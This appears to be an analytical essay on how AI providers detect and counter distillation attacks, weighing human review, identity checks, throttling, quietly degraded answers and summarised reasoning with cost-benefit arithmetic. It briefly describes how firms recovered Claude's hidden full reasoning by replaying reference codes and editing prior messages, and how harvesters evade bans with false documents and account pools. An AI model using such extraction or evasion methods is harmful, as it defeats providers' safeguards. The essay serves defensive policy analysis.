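| Response | University team | Harvester |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Keeps working while a stranger reads its prompts | Keeps collecting until the review ends |
| Identity check | Sends ten sets of documents | Uses false documents or changes accounts |
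| Limit of 100 requests per account per day | Needs 13 days for each run of 12,730 requests instead of 5 | Adds accounts |
| Quiet alteration of answers | May publish a wrong score | Collects worse data, unless it notices |
| Ban | Loses ten accounts until an appeal succeeds | Moves to another pool |

Human review is the only measure whose main purpose is to raise p, the share of flagged accounts that are harvesting outputs. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,045 flagged accounts, correctly identify 90% of the harvesters and mistake 5% of the legitimate customers for harvesters. About 40 harvesting accounts and 50 legitimate ones would remain flagged, raising p from 4.3% to 45%. If the reviewers see only the same narrow topics and templates that triggered the detector, they might mistake half of the legitimate customers for harvesters, and p would reach only 7.5%. Reviewers therefore need different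 evidence, such as contracts, payment records or an explanation from the customer. At an hour per account, the review would take 26 people a week.

Khilar recommends human review before enforcement, because his monitor flags evaluations as readily as harvesting. He also warns that monitoring a whole population pools every user's queries and can create new ways for private information to leak. Human review intrudes further on privacy, because someone reads what particular customers wrote.

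### Attribution before action

Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a specific organisation first, so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This can raise p, because evidence linking many accounts to one company makes an innocent explanation less likely for each. It can also raise r, because closing all the accounts together leaves the harvester fewer to switch to.

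However, the investigation takes time, and at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, each extra week would have allowed about 20 million more exchanges. Attribution also doesn't guarantee that the provider has found every account. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had identified Alibaba before it closed the first pool, so the case can't show how much attribution helps.

Attribution also matters because harvesters often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The blocking rule is based on the assumption that only false flags hurt innocent customers, but blocking one of these companies would hurt an innocent customer even though the flag is correct. The provider can instead cancel the stolen key and issue a new one, which stops the harvester from using that key without closing the company's account.

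### Identity checks

When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, it can require a customer to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. For most honest customers this costs much less than a ban. Suppose the check costs a legitimate customer 5% as much as a ban and stops 80% as many harvests. If a ban has an r of 0.1 and B is 100 times C, the threshold for the check is

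0.05 / (0.08 × 100 + 0.05) ≈ 0.6%,

compared with 9.1% for the ban. A flag that is right 4.3% of the time would then justify asking for documents, but not closing the account.

The check establishes who the customer is but not what the outputs are for. The university team would pass, and so would an established company that quietly trains a rival model. MiniMax's shell company might pass too, while a scientist in an unsupported country would fail even if their work were honest.

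### Randomised throttling

Throttling, which slows down an account's requests, hurts people with large, urgent jobs most. Limited to 500 requests a day, the law firm with 40,000 leases would need 80 days instead of one night.

Khilar's active test uses throttling as an experiment. The provider slows down a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks. If the group's work moves to other accounts in those weeks, the accounts probably belong to one operation.

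Suppose the provider slows the group in six randomly chosen weeks out of twelve, a choice it could make in 924 ways. If nobody moves work to other accounts, the choice has no effect on those accounts' traffic, so the probability that the chosen weeks show the largest increase of all 924 possible choices is 1 in 924, or about 0.1%. This holds even if customers' interests change from week to week or a harvester expands slowly, because the provider picks the weeks at random and doesn't rely on past traffic.

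In simulations, the test flagged every campaign that moved work from throttled accounts to other accounts. It also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams whose software did the same. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 1.02 and 1.22, so a positive result barely helps distinguish the two. A class of students should produce a negative result, since one student's homework doesn't move to another's account. The test can help clear groups whose members only work on the same subject, but not companies whose accounts run the same program.

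A harvester could avoid detection by leaving the throttled work where it is, but its collection would then slow down. The greater drawback is that twelve weekly periods take 84 days, and Anthropic's figures for Alibaba's campaign cover only 92 days. During those weeks the provider would also slow every legitimate account in the flagged group, before it knew whether any account in the group had done anything wrong.

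### Quiet alteration of answers

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026 recommends three immediate actions: improving detection, changing the answers given to suspected harvesters, and sharing intelligence. Its warning signs include sudden maximum usage, enterprise-scale throughput, and heavy use relative to the subscription. SecureWorld reports several more from the technical part of the document, including similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". But the lower end of that range is within legitimate use, since the university team sends 25,510 requests on one topic and the law firm sends 40,000.

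The more unusual advice is to change the answers a suspected harvester receives. According to SecureWorld, a provider could reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The provider wouldn't tell the suspected harvester, who could then move to another route, but the agencies want it to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

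Giving flagged accounts poorer answers could in principle achieve a higher r than banning them. A banned harvester knows at once that it needs new accounts, while one that receives poorer answers may keep collecting them for months and train on them. But the agencies also report that harvesters run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A harvester could send the same questions through an unflagged account and compare the answers. Ordinary customers have no reason to do that, so they may be less likely than harvesters to find out that their answers have been made worse.

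The main objection, from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, is that a wrongly flagged customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. Such a customer can't appeal, so the mistake lasts until the provider discovers it. The exemption for researchers helps only those the provider has already recognised, and the university team is at risk because it isn't one of them.

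How serious it is to alter a flagged account's answers depends on the alteration and the strength of the evidence. A different but correct explanation would do little harm to most customers, whereas shallower reasoning could lead to a wrong answer in a medical or legal task. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as covering "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the advisory's summary applies it to "suspected" attempts. An account with a 4.3% probability of harvesting might count as suspected, but nobody could be highly confident that it was harvesting.

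Quietly altering answers also harms customers whom no detector has flagged. Now that the practice is public, as SecureWorld observes, any heavy user can wonder whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from a hidden penalty.

### Protection that needs no flag

A provider can avoid mistaken flags by changing the outputs all users receive so that they are less useful to harvesters. Anthropic, for example, provides summaries of Claude's reasoning, each with a reference code that lets the company's own system look up the full version later. Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving the code, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the code back into the full reasoning. Editing the instructions and messages that come before the reasoning is another common way to extract it, so with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

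There is better evidence for this approach than for bans. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that harvesters collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so it would also record a reduction if a harvester switched to a method it doesn't detect.

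A 90% cut in data also prevents less than 90% of the harm. Khilar's student model got nearly half of its gain from the first 1,000 of 10,000 answers, so the same cut would have reduced that gain by only 53%.

Measures that apply to everyone have to be cheap, because every legitimate customer bears the cost. Suppose 0.05% of accounts are harvesting, B is 100 times C, and a measure prevents 90% of the harm. The average benefit per account is

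0.0005 × 0.9 × 100C = 0.045C,

so the measure is worthwhile if it costs the average legitimate customer less than about 4.5% of what a wrongful ban would. Summarised reasoning probably meets that test for a customer who only wants the answer. It may not for researchers who study how models reason, and it does nothing to stop a harvester who wants only final answers or grades.
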